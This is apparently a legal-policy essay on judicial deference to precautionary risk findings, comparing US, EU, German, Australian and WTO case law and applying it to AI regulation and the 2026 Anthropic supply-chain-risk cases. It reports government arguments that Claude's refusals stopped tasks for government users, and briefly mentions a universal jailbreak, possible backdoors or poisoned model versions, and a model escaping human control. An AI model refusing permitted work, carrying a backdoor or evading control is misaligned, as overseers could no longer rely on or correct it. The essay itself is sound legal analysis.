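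An AI law that put the burden of proof on developers would probably also let an agency refuse a model because evidence was missing. The agency might not have to specify in advance which study would satisfy it, though a published list of required tests would be fairer.

### What changes at a trial?

An agency may rely on a weak study if it explains why it is doing so. At a trial, however, the judge first decides whether an expert may testify about the study.

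The modern rules for scientific testimony come from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to admit such testimony only if it is relevant and reliable. A judge can ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method is wrong, what standards control its use, and how widely scientists accept it.

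In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited four studies of workers and an experiment in which infant mice developed cancer after very large doses. The trial judge examined each study and excluded the testimony, because the mice had a different kind of cancer and none of the worker studies clearly tied PCBs to lung cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion, reasoning that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and an expert's opinion.

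Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains these requirements. Since December 2023, it has expressly required the side calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets them.

The EPA might have had trouble defending its case on lead under the rules for expert testimony at trial. Its surveys of street workers and its calculation based on one volunteer could each have looked inadequate alone, but the D.C. Circuit let the agency combine them. A trial judge may also let an expert combine weak studies, but after *Joiner* she doesn't have to.

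For AI, a law that sent disputes to a trial judge would therefore change which studies count:

- Repeatable tests: A count of the software flaws a model can exploit would be easy to admit, because the other side can run the test again.
- Human trials: An agency could use the laboratory trial with 153 novices as one suggestive result among several. A judge might exclude an expert who said it proved that models help novices.
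- Red-team results: Nobody knows how often red teams miss a universal jailbreak, so the government could challenge a developer's report that they found none.
- Forecasts: An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% has no record of similar predictions to show. Her testimony would be the hardest to admit.
- New studies: The parties could bring in research that came out after the agency acted, which they normally can't do when a court reviews the administrative record.

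Judges usually screen experts less strictly when there is no jury, and they can admit doubtful evidence and give it little weight. A trial also helps a developer, whose lawyers can question the government's experts and demand their raw data. Anthropic had no chance to do either before the June suspension.

Trials are slow and rely on one judge. Reserve Mining's trial took nine months, and an appeals court later removed the judge for bias, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976). Anthropic's draft bill would probably make disputes more like trials, because Commerce would have to ask a judge to halt a model. Congress could reduce the risk of losing useful evidence by telling the judge to admit any relevant test and decide how much weight it deserves.

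### Refusing a model on two conflicting evaluations

Suppose Congress lets an agency refuse any model that "presents a significant risk of a major cyberattack". The agency carries the burden of proof, and a court reviews its decision on the administrative record.

Suppose a developer hires 400 people with ordinary computer skills to attack a copy of a hospital's network. Each spends a day trying to get the model's help, and none breaks in. The agency gives ten professional security testers three weeks with the same model and safeguards, and four break in. The agency refuses to approve the model, and the developer sues.

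Both results can be true. No successes among 400 people is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean up to 750 break-ins if 100,000 such people tried. Four successes among ten professionals is consistent with a rate from about 12% to 74%. The dispute is about which group resembles the people who would attack a hospital, and how much the model helped them. The agency should also have given ten similar professionals the same task without the model, since the original ten might have broken in without it.

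Suppose it did, and only one of them succeeded. That supports the agency, but a difference between four in ten and one in ten could easily be luck. Whether the refusal survives would depend mostly on what the agency wrote:

| What the agency wrote | Likely result | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals resemble the professionals. The comparison is small, but other tests point the same way, and milder limits would not work. | The court upholds the refusal. | *Ethyl*, *Marsh* |
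| "We refuse every model that might be dangerous." | The agency loses, because it found no significant risk. | *Benzene* |
| Nothing about the test with 400 people | The agency loses, because it ignored important evidence. | *State Farm* |
| No reply to the objection that real hospitals have alarms and the copy had none | The agency probably loses if the alarms could have changed the result. | *Ohio v. EPA* |
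| No discussion of the developer's plan to vet users, after the agency had called such plans critical | The agency may lose, unless the plan could not have changed its decision. | *Wages* |
| Theft of patients' records counts as a "major cyberattack". | The judge decides for herself what the phrase means. | *Loper Bright* |

A court would probably also uphold an approval on the same evidence. The agency could say that the comparison was too small, that real hospitals have better defences, and that defenders would benefit from the model. The agency would get to choose between these readings, and the developer could win only by showing a flaw in its explanation.

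If Congress had put the burden of proof on the developer, the agency could more easily defend a refusal in court. It could refuse the model because the developer had not shown that skilled attackers would fail, much as the FDA refused flavoured e-cigarette liquids.

At a trial, the judge would probably admit the professionals' test because others could repeat it. The developer would argue that there is too great a gap between a copied network and real hospitals. The government would then have to persuade the judge that it was right about the risk, and it might fail because each group had only ten people.

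How long courts take could matter more than how closely they check the evidence. The EPA issued its lead rule in 1973 and won in court in 1976. The FDA refused the e-cigarette liquids in 2021, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2025. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so if a refused model stayed off the market throughout such a lawsuit, the developer could win only after the model was no longer worth selling. A court that only reads a written record can work much faster than one that hears witnesses for 139 days, so Congress could reasonably require a ruling within weeks.

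## How do courts outside the United States apply precaution?

A company in the European Union can ask a court to cancel a restriction on the grounds that officials misapplied the precautionary principle. Judges therefore have to decide how much evidence officials need before acting, who must prove what, and what officials must write if they reject their own scientists' advice. Courts in Germany and Australia, and the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO), have answered these questions differently.

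### An antibiotic in animal feed

For more than thirty years, farmers gave pigs and poultry small doses of an antibiotic called virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Doctors didn't use it, but two related drugs looked like a last resort against hospital infections that resisted the usual treatment. The worry was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, so that the related drugs would stop working, but nobody had proved that this happened.

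Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998, although its own veterinary laboratory saw no serious risk at the time because Danish hospitals weren't using the related drugs. The European Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion. The committee replied in July that Denmark had no new evidence of resistance passing to people and faced no imminent risk. It shared the general concern about resistance genes in farm animals, but said a full assessment would need measurements of how often resistance spreads. It was confident that no harm would occur in the meantime.

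Denmark then submitted a study on live rats as further evidence that resistance could spread. The committee said that the study added nothing new, but gave no reasons. In December the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the EU's ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, quotes the main rule, which is that officials don't need conclusive proof but can't act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". Before acting, they must get as thorough an expert assessment as the circumstances allow. If the evidence is stronger than conjecture, politicians may decide how much risk society should accept, but they can't insist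 on zero risk, because nobody can prove that a product will never do harm.

The Council was also free to reject the committee's conclusion, since the scientists had no democratic mandate. But officials who depart from such an opinion must explain why, and their reasons must be at least as scientifically sound as the opinion. They can get a further opinion from the same committee, cite other evidence of equal weight, or use the parts of the committee's reasoning that they accept. The Council had mostly relied on the committee's analysis but disagreed with it about whether to wait for measurements. At the hearing, the Council's lawyer went further and argued that nothing the committee said could influence the Council's position, but the judges rejected that argument.

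The committee's main finding was about imminent risk in Denmark, while the Council was worried about long-term risk across Europe, so they were partly answering different questions. Segnana adds that the judges regarded antibiotic resistance as virtually irreversible, which made waiting more dangerous.

The ruling's weakness is that officials can pick the parts of a scientific opinion that suit them. The committee had also pointed out that France allowed virginiamycin on farms and a related drug in hospitals, and that doctors' use of the related drug had not suffered. A duty to give scientific reasons protects a company only if judges can recognise a poor scientific argument.

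### Approving a product and taking it away

Under European law, a company that wants approval for a pesticide or a medicine must prove its case. In September 2016, 21 activists damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate in French shops. At their trial they argued that the EU's pesticide law breached the precautionary principle because manufacturers supply the safety studies themselves.

In *Blaise*, the European Court of Justice (2019), the EU's highest court, upheld the EU's pesticide approval law. It reasoned that requiring the manufacturer to produce the evidence supports precaution, because officials then don't presume that a pesticide is harmless. But officials must check that a reliable institution did the studies using accepted methods. They must also look for research that contradicts the studies, and can't automatically give the manufacturer's results more weight. If the manufacturer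 still hasn't proved its case, officials must refuse approval, and don't need to run a second assessment first.

Under the same rule, an AI regulator could use a developer's own evaluations but could not rely on them alone. The judges also required officials to assess how a pesticide's ingredients act together. By analogy, testing a model on its own would not be enough if the developer planned to sell it with access to a web browser and customers' email.

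Once a medicine is approved, the burden of proof moves to the authorities. *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002) was about appetite suppressants that carried a risk of a rare and usually fatal lung disease. In 1996, the EU's drug committee recommended keeping them on sale with new warnings. Patients lost 2 to 5 kilograms on average and regained the weight when they stopped taking the drugs. In 1999, the committee decided that obesity drugs had to work in the long term and that these did not. The Commission ordered their withdrawal in 2000.

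The committee had used the same data both times, and the Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawal. It held that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawal and that, even if it had, a change of medical opinion without new data was not enough. To withdraw a medicine, officials need "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts about it, though the evidence need not resolve the scientific uncertainty. The court allowed an exception if officials acknowledge in detail that their earlier assessment was wrong. The Commission appealed and lost in 2003, but the higher court ruled only on the Commission's powers and did not decide whether new data were needed.

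Requiring new data stops officials from withdrawing a product merely because prevailing opinion has changed. If judges applied this requirement strictly, it would be a poor rule for AI, because researchers may find a better way to interpret old test results before anyone has run a new test.

In 2013 the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides to protect bees. Bayer, which made two of them, complained that the Commission had rushed. The EU's food safety agency had about eight months for its assessment, and the guidance on testing for some of the risks was unfinished. The General Court of the European Union, formerly the Court of First Instance, accepted that with more time the agency might have ruled out some risks that didn't exist. But it also accepted that officials had to balance speed against completeness, and it called the eight months neither excessively short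 nor unusual (*The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions*, 2018).

The European Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021 and added that the Commission may open a review of an approved pesticide at any time, even without new science. To change or withdraw the approval, the Commission must still conclude, in the light of new scientific and technical knowledge, that the pesticide no longer meets the legal criteria. A Bayer spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2021) that the ruling gave the Commission "almost carte blanche", which is true only of its power to open a review.

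The General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, on the same day it first ruled against Bayer. It held that the Commission's failure to compare the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing was itself a breach of the precautionary principle. The ruling partly addresses Sunstein's complaint that precaution overlooks the harm a restriction can do.

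### Residual risk in Germany

A farmer challenged the permit for a fast breeder reactor near his land at Kalkar, and the case reached Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 1978. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator had taken the precautions that "the state of science and technology" required. The judges had to decide whether that phrase was too vague to be constitutional and how much danger could remain after a technology was licensed.

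They held that it was, because a fixed list of precautions would soon be out of date. They also read the phrase strictly, so the authority must refuse the licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary but engineers can't yet build it. But the judges refused to require absolute safety, since that would rule out almost every technology. The operator has to exclude damage by the standard of "practical reason", and everyone has to live with the residual risk.

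For AI, this would mean a developer could not defend weak safeguards by showing they were the best available. A German court might treat an occasional minor jailbreak as residual risk, but it would find it much harder to classify a universal jailbreak that unlocked help with biological weapons that way. The judges gave no figure for where residual risk begins.

The Kalkar reactor was finished in the 1980s but never ran, and the site is now an amusement park.

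In a 1985 case about a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl, Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the executive is responsible for investigating and assessing risk, and that courts may not replace its assessment with their own. Opponents of the plant wanted a protective shell in case the reactor's pressure vessel burst, and a lower court had agreed with them. The federal court upheld the permit without the shell.

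The Wyhl judges attached conditions to this deference. Officials must consider every scientifically tenable view rather than simply follow the majority of experts. They must also make cautious assumptions and guard against harm that science can neither confirm nor rule out. A court can still overturn a permit if officials had too little information or made arbitrary assumptions. Protesters who had occupied the site in 1975 lost in court, but the plant was never built.

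### When does the burden shift?

The clearest step-by-step version of the principle comes from a dispute about phone antennas. Telstra, Australia's largest telephone company, wanted to put them on the roof of a recreation club in a Sydney suburb. Residents feared the radiation, and Hornsby Shire Council refused permission. In *Telstra v Hornsby* (2006), Brian Preston, the chief judge of New South Wales's environmental court, held that the precautionary principle applies only if two conditions are both met:

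- There is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, with some scientific basis for it.
- There is considerable scientific uncertainty about that damage.

If both conditions are met, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. The decision-maker assumes that the threat is real unless the developer shows that it is negligible. Even if the developer fails, the decision-maker doesn't have to refuse the project. She weighs the assumed damage against the project's benefits and chooses a measure in proportion to the threat, such as approval in stages with monitoring.

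Telstra's antennas would have produced radiation far below the Australian safety limit. Preston found no threat of serious damage, so the burden of proof did not shift to Telstra, and he approved the antennas. He gave little weight to fears unsupported by evidence. Unlike the judges in the American and EU cases, he made the planning decision again himself instead of reviewing the council's reasons.

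Preston's test would work well for disputes about jailbreaks. Officials would first have to show that a model has a dangerous capability. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards stop attackers from using it. But a developer could win at the first step simply because nobody had checked the model for that capability, so the test works only alongside a duty to run evaluations.

### Beef hormones and minority science

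WTO judges have to consider whether a government is using a health scare to keep out foreign goods, which national courts usually don't. In 1989 the European Community stopped importing beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained. WTO rules require governments to base food safety measures on a risk assessment, except for provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The Europeans didn't rely on the exception because they meant the ban to be permanent.

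In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the precautionary principle could not override the need for a risk assessment. But it allowed governments to act on a minority view from "qualified and respected sources", and it did not require them to quantify the risk. Like the EU judges in *Pfizer*, it held that the theoretical uncertainty that always remains could not justify a restriction.

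The Europeans lost because their evidence wasn't specific enough. They had general studies linking hormones to cancer, but the studies of hormone residues in meat had found the residues safe if farmers used the hormones properly. One expert, George Lucier, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would develop breast cancer, one of them from eating treated beef. The Appellate Body found this insufficient because he had not studied the residues himself. It objected to the basis for the estimate, not its size, although one in a million is far below the one-in-a-thousand risk in the *Benzene* case.

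The Europeans commissioned more research and in 2003 passed a new law that banned one hormone, oestradiol, permanently and five others provisionally. The United States and Canada kept the trade sanctions they had imposed after the first case, and a WTO panel largely took their side. In *Continued Suspension* (2008), the Appellate Body overturned the panel's findings against the new law. It said the panel had compared the experts and followed those it found more convincing, when it should have asked whether the European assessment came from respected scientists, used sound methods and coherent reasoning, and supported the ban.

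The panel had also demanded a "critical mass" of new evidence before a government could call evidence that had once seemed adequate insufficient. The Appellate Body thought this was too strict, because new studies can reopen a question without overturning everything scientists believed before. But a government that acts provisionally must use the information it has, look for more, and review the measure within a reasonable time.

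The Appellate Body couldn't decide whether the new bans complied with WTO rules. In 2009 the two sides began to settle the dispute with a larger import quota for hormone-free beef.

These rules cover food and animal and plant health, so they would not apply directly to a ban on an AI model, but they are still useful as a standard for evidence. A study showing that language models in general help hackers would be like the general studies of hormones and cancer, while a test of the specific model with its actual safeguards would be like a study of residues in meat.

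### How different is American review?

| | How much evidence permits action | What reasons officials must give |
|---|---|---|
| United States, arbitrary-and-capricious review | Depends on the statute; suggestive studies can be enough | A rational explanation that deals with the important evidence and objections |
| EU | More than conjecture, less than proof | Reasons as scientific as the expert opinion they reject, and a comparison of acting with not acting |
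| Germany, nuclear licensing | Harm that science can neither confirm nor rule out | An adequate investigation, cautious assumptions and attention to minority views |
| New South Wales | A plausible threat of serious or irreversible damage, and considerable uncertainty | A measure in proportion to the threat; the judge may decide afresh |
| WTO, food safety | Respected science about the specific risk, even if it is a minority view | A coherent link between the science and the measure; further research if it is provisional |

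European and American courts differ less on precaution than is commonly thought. The EPA's case against lead in petrol, which drew on many suggestive studies, would probably have satisfied the judges in *Pfizer*. OSHA's policy of presuming that every carcinogen is dangerous at any level would have run into difficulty in the EU courts too, because they do not allow rules that aim for zero risk.

American and EU law differ most when a statute doesn't mention precaution. An American agency needs authority from its own statute to act on uncertain evidence, whereas in the EU precaution is a general principle of law that applies to health and the environment across all policies. The EU's virginiamycin ban might well have failed the *Benzene* plurality's test, because the Council could not have shown that a significant risk was more likely than not.

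EU law is stricter than American law about the reasons officials must give for overruling their own scientists. An American agency must explain itself, but no general rule sets the scientific quality of the explanation. Under *Pfizer*, Commerce would have needed a written scientific answer to CAISI's testers if the testers really had endorsed Fable 5's safeguards. But once EU officials have given proper reasons, judges overturn the officials' reading of the science only for a "manifest error", which is about as deferential as American review.

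### If the Commission restricted an AI model

A developer could challenge an AI Act restriction in the General Court, but the court is very unlikely to rule on a general-purpose AI model by December 2026. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin only in August 2026, and Pfizer waited more than three years for its judgment. The nearest European precedent is Italy's restriction of ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, but the Italian authority acted under privacy law and did not have to assess catastrophic risk.

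The two tests on a copied hospital network can illustrate what the judges would probably ask if the Commission ordered the developer to withdraw the model even though the Commission's scientific panel saw no imminent risk in the results. In one test, none of 400 ordinary users broke in with the model's help. In the other, four of ten professionals broke in with the model, compared with one of another ten without it.

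- Is the risk more than hypothetical? Probably, because professionals broke in using this model. A forecast that some future version might escape human control, with no experiment behind it, would be much easier to attack as conjecture.
- Did the Commission answer its panel? It could accept the panel's account of the tests and explain why hospitals should expect attackers more like the professionals. Saying only that it preferred to be careful would not be enough.
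- Who carries the burden of proof? The Commission does, because the AI Act lets developers release models without approval. *Artegodan* would then suggest that it needs solid evidence raising reasonable doubts. A judge might accept less, since the makers of the appetite suppressants had at least once proved their case to a regulator and an AI developer has not.
- Did the Commission consider the cost of acting? After the fipronil case, it should compare the attacks it might prevent with the software flaws that defenders would no longer find.
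- Would a milder measure work? The Commission would have to explain why it could not simply limit security work to verified users.

Delay would be the developer's biggest problem. It could ask the court to suspend the order during the lawsuit, but the president of the Court of First Instance refused Pfizer's request in 1999 because economic interests could not outweigh public health. Virginiamycin stayed out of feed throughout the lawsuit, which Pfizer lost. A developer that won too late to sell its model might also get no compensation. *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market* (Salvatore, 2017) describes how Artegodan sought damages after winning its case and the court held that an unlawful withdrawal did not by itself entitle it to any.

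The Commission could reduce this unfairness by borrowing the WTO's conditions for provisional measures. It could restrict the model for 60 days and pay for a larger test with, say, 100 professionals in each group. If the success rates stayed at 40% and 10%, luck could no longer plausibly explain the gap. If the gap disappeared, the Commission could lift the restriction while the model was still worth selling.

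## Where should deference to a regulator's risk finding stop?

Judges have to accept some risk findings they wouldn't have made themselves, or they would be doing the regulator's job. But an official can describe a guess, a grudge or a mistake as a risk finding. In 2026 two federal courts reviewed the US military's finding that Anthropic was a security risk and reached opposite results on much the same facts.

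### Choosing without a decisive reason

The law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule make the strongest case for deference in *Thin Rationality Review* (2016). Regulators often find that the evidence supports several options about equally and that more research isn't worth doing, but they still have to choose. Gersen and Vermeule argue that a regulator can act rationally if she has a good reason to decide now, even without a decisive reason to prefer her choice to the nearest alternative.

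Suppose an AI agency refuses any model that helps too many of ten professional testers break into a copy of a hospital's network. The agency may have good reasons to set the limit between two and five testers, but nothing in the evidence favours three over four. A court that demanded a decisive reason for choosing three would either block every limit or push the agency to invent a reason.

In a 2011 article, Emily Hammond Meazell criticises what she calls "super deference", the extra trust that courts give to agencies' scientific judgements and usually trace to *Baltimore Gas*. She wants judges to act more like translators, making agencies explain their science in terms that other non-scientists can follow. Legislators and the public need that explanation too.

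An experiment can show how many mice develop cancer at a high dose, but to estimate how many people will develop it at a far lower dose, an agency has to pick a formula, and the choice depends partly on how cautious it wants to be. Wendy Wagner's *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) argues that agencies often present such choices as scientific results, partly because a scientific answer attracts less opposition and more deference from courts. An AI agency could do the same by announcing that a model scored 62 on a cyber test and that danger begins at 60, without explaining that testers measured the score but someone chose the threshold.

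If courts punish agencies for admitting that they made a choice, agencies will disguise it. Judges should therefore accept an explanation like "we had to pick a number and preferred to be cautious" if Congress left the choice to the agency. They should examine more closely a claim that the science required that particular number.

### Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The Anthropic dispute was about what the military buys, not what the public may use, but it is the closest test yet of how much American courts will defer to officials' findings about an AI model.

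US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

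On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, did not finish the written justification, a four-page memo, until March 2. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

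Michael made three main technical claims:

- Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation.
- Claude could "drift", meaning that it could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.
- The model was a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California examined these claims in her August 27 summary judgment order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The installed model doesn't change by itself. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

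The government stopped defending the claim about control during operations and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin observed that many software suppliers could try the same thing, so Anthropic differed only in that officials no longer trusted it.

She ruled for Anthropic on four main grounds:

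1. Speech: The government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment.
2. Notice: Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued, and the government had shown no emergency that justified the delay.
3. Legal power: The statute covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. An open argument about contract terms is neither. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his ban on outside business dealings.
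4. Reasoning: The explanation contradicted the evidence and looked like a pretext, since Hegseth had announced the result before anyone wrote the analysis.

Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the department free to stop buying Claude.

### The same dispute in Washington

A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the designation Hegseth had made under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains their reasoning in detail.

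| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the statute covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No; training Claude to refuse tasks is enough |
| Could a milder measure have worked? | Hegseth asserted that none would, but discussed none | A clean break was reasonable, because checking each use of Claude would be slow and uncertain |
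| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes; a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Was it retaliation? | Yes | No; the cause was a disputed contract term |

The different wording of the statutes explains why the courts disagreed about motive, but not why they disagreed about notice and retaliation, which are constitutional questions. Lin did have stronger evidence of retaliation in one respect, because she was also reviewing the angry public orders of February 27.

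The government's best argument was about reliability. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Anthropic had also raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports in the court record identified as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Software that refuses a task is a problem for a commander even if the supplier meant well. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates.

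The government also argued that courts should defer most to predictions about national security. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation during the lawsuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

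The evidence of unreliability was thin, however. Lin found that one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix it. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive had also told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in Washington, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Both remarks apply equally to any model that replaces Claude.

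Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", next to words like "sabotage", meant something hostile or deceptive. She also thought the majority's reading would let officials label any contractor a risk for enforcing a lawful restriction the officials disliked. National Law Review adds that the ruling could cover a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay.

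The majority's reading is awkward for AI safety because regulators want developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the statute now treats that training as a possible security risk. Within four months, Anthropic faced one government order for restricting Claude too much and another after a report that Fable 5's safeguards blocked too little.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government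 had appealed against Lin's earlier, temporary order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The Washington case probably matters more for a future gate. The FRONTIER Act would send challenges to the federal trial court in Washington, which has to follow the D.C. Circuit's decisions.

### Six places to stop

A court can't sensibly defer to a risk finding if the regulator hasn't disclosed written reasons for it. In an emergency, officials may have to act before writing their reasons, but they can produce a page within a few days. A standard phrase shouldn't count as a reason. For example, Hegseth stated that milder measures were not available, but his letters to Congress didn't name any, even though the statute in the California case required him to discuss them.

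The D.C. Circuit was more lenient about skipped procedure. Anthropic says in its petition that the majority excused the lapses because earlier consultation would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That reasoning would let officials skip procedure if they were unwilling to change their minds.

Deference should stop when a finding depends on a false factual premise. Some mistakes are harmless, so a judge should set the false premise aside and check whether the remaining reasons still support the finding. Without the claim about control during operations, Michael's memo was mostly about distrust. The same test would have been useful for Fable 5. If Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, it would have refuted the claim that the jailbreak added danger. The officials' wish for time to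 strengthen their own defences could still have stood as a reason if Commerce had included it in the order.

**Unequal treatment of similar products** is a reason to question a regulator's finding rather than stop deferring to it at once. A regulator who finds a fault in one model shouldn't have to test every rival before acting. But if a rival's model then gives the same result on the same test, she should treat both alike or explain why she doesn't. Just Security noted that Commerce could have ended speculation about why it had singled out Anthropic if it had published guidance on the threat and on whether it applied to other models.

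The D.C. Circuit could point to a real difference, since Anthropic had refused a term the department considered essential. The refusal matters to a customer choosing a supplier but would be irrelevant to a regulator deciding whether the public may use a model.

Michael's memo presented a value choice as a measurement. It described a "risk level" that rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, again during the negotiations, and further when the company talked to the press, but the record contained no technical evidence for these increases. A court should make the agency separate what it measured from what it chose. The court can then defer to the measurement if the method was sound, and to the choice if Congress gave the agency the authority to make it. If Congress didn't, better data would not make the decision lawful.

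Judges need no scientific training to work out why an official acted, so they owe his expertise no deference when a company alleges retaliation. In Lin's court, Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same punishment without the criticism. The second step matters for public safety because a hostile official may still be right that a model is dangerous.

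The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the department's interest in a deal with Anthropic. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin took this as a sign that he didn't really fear sabotage. The D.C. Circuit treated the department's continued interest in a deal, after years of Anthropic's advocacy, as a sign that it was not punishing speech. Both inferences are reasonable, which is a good reason to keep the people who test a model apart from those who negotiate with its developer. If CAISI had independently found a danger and published its method, a regulator could much more easily prove that it would have acted regardless of the developer's speech.

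Deference should stop where an agency acts beyond its legal power. The judge decides that question for herself, however good the evidence of danger is. The disagreement about "manipulate" shows that this limit can still be hard to predict. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described different threats. In an emergency, the rule may also leave an official who sees a real danger with no power to stop it. Congress can fix that by granting a short emergency power. If a court instead stretched an old statute to cover the emergency, every later official would have the broader power too.

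### When Congress keeps judges out

None of these limits helps a company that can't get ordinary court review. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public comment and court review. A judge therefore couldn't have reviewed the Fable 5 order, or Commerce's evidence for it, under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

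Congress had understandable reasons for this. Export decisions often depend on intelligence and diplomacy, and a foreign buyer could stock up during litigation. Those reasons apply better to a shipment of chips to a Chinese company than to an order that, in practice, took a product away from American users.

Two kinds of claim remain. The first is that officials plainly exceeded their legal power, which is very hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged export restrictions that the Commerce Department had imposed over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend them because the company had not shown a clear violation of the statute. Anthropic would have faced the same problem in June. Mayer Brown called Commerce's legal grounds novel, but a novel reading of a statute is not necessarily a clear violation of it.

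The other route is a constitutional claim. A developer could claim retaliation, as Anthropic did in California, though it would need evidence of Commerce's motives. It could also claim that it had no fair chance to respond. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit still held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Lin cites an August 2026 ruling in which the same court applied a similar rule to Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

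The government would reply that it had to act urgently and that nobody has a guaranteed right to trade with foreigners. The urgency argument is persuasive on the first day of a suspension but much weaker by day nineteen. Congress could keep the exemption for ordinary export decisions and restore normal review for any order that removes a product from the American market for more than, say, 14 days.

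### How can a court test secret evidence?

Gibson Dunn (2026) filed a brief for 149 former judges who argue that ordinary court review has no national-security exception. Judges do need a way to handle secrets, however, since an agency can't publish a list of unrepaired flaws in power stations. There are several options:

- Private reading: The judge reads the evidence alone. This is quick and safe, but nobody is there to point out a mistake.
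- Cleared counsel: The company's lawyer gets a security clearance and reads the evidence in a secure room, as lawyers for Guantánamo detainees have done. The lawyer usually can't discuss it with the client.
- Special advocate: Britain uses independent lawyers who see the secret material and argue for the excluded side. They face similar limits on talking to that side afterwards.
- Unclassified summary: The government removes the sensitive details and gives the company the rest. In *Al Haramain* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury should have considered a summary or a cleared lawyer before relying on secret evidence against an Oregon charity.

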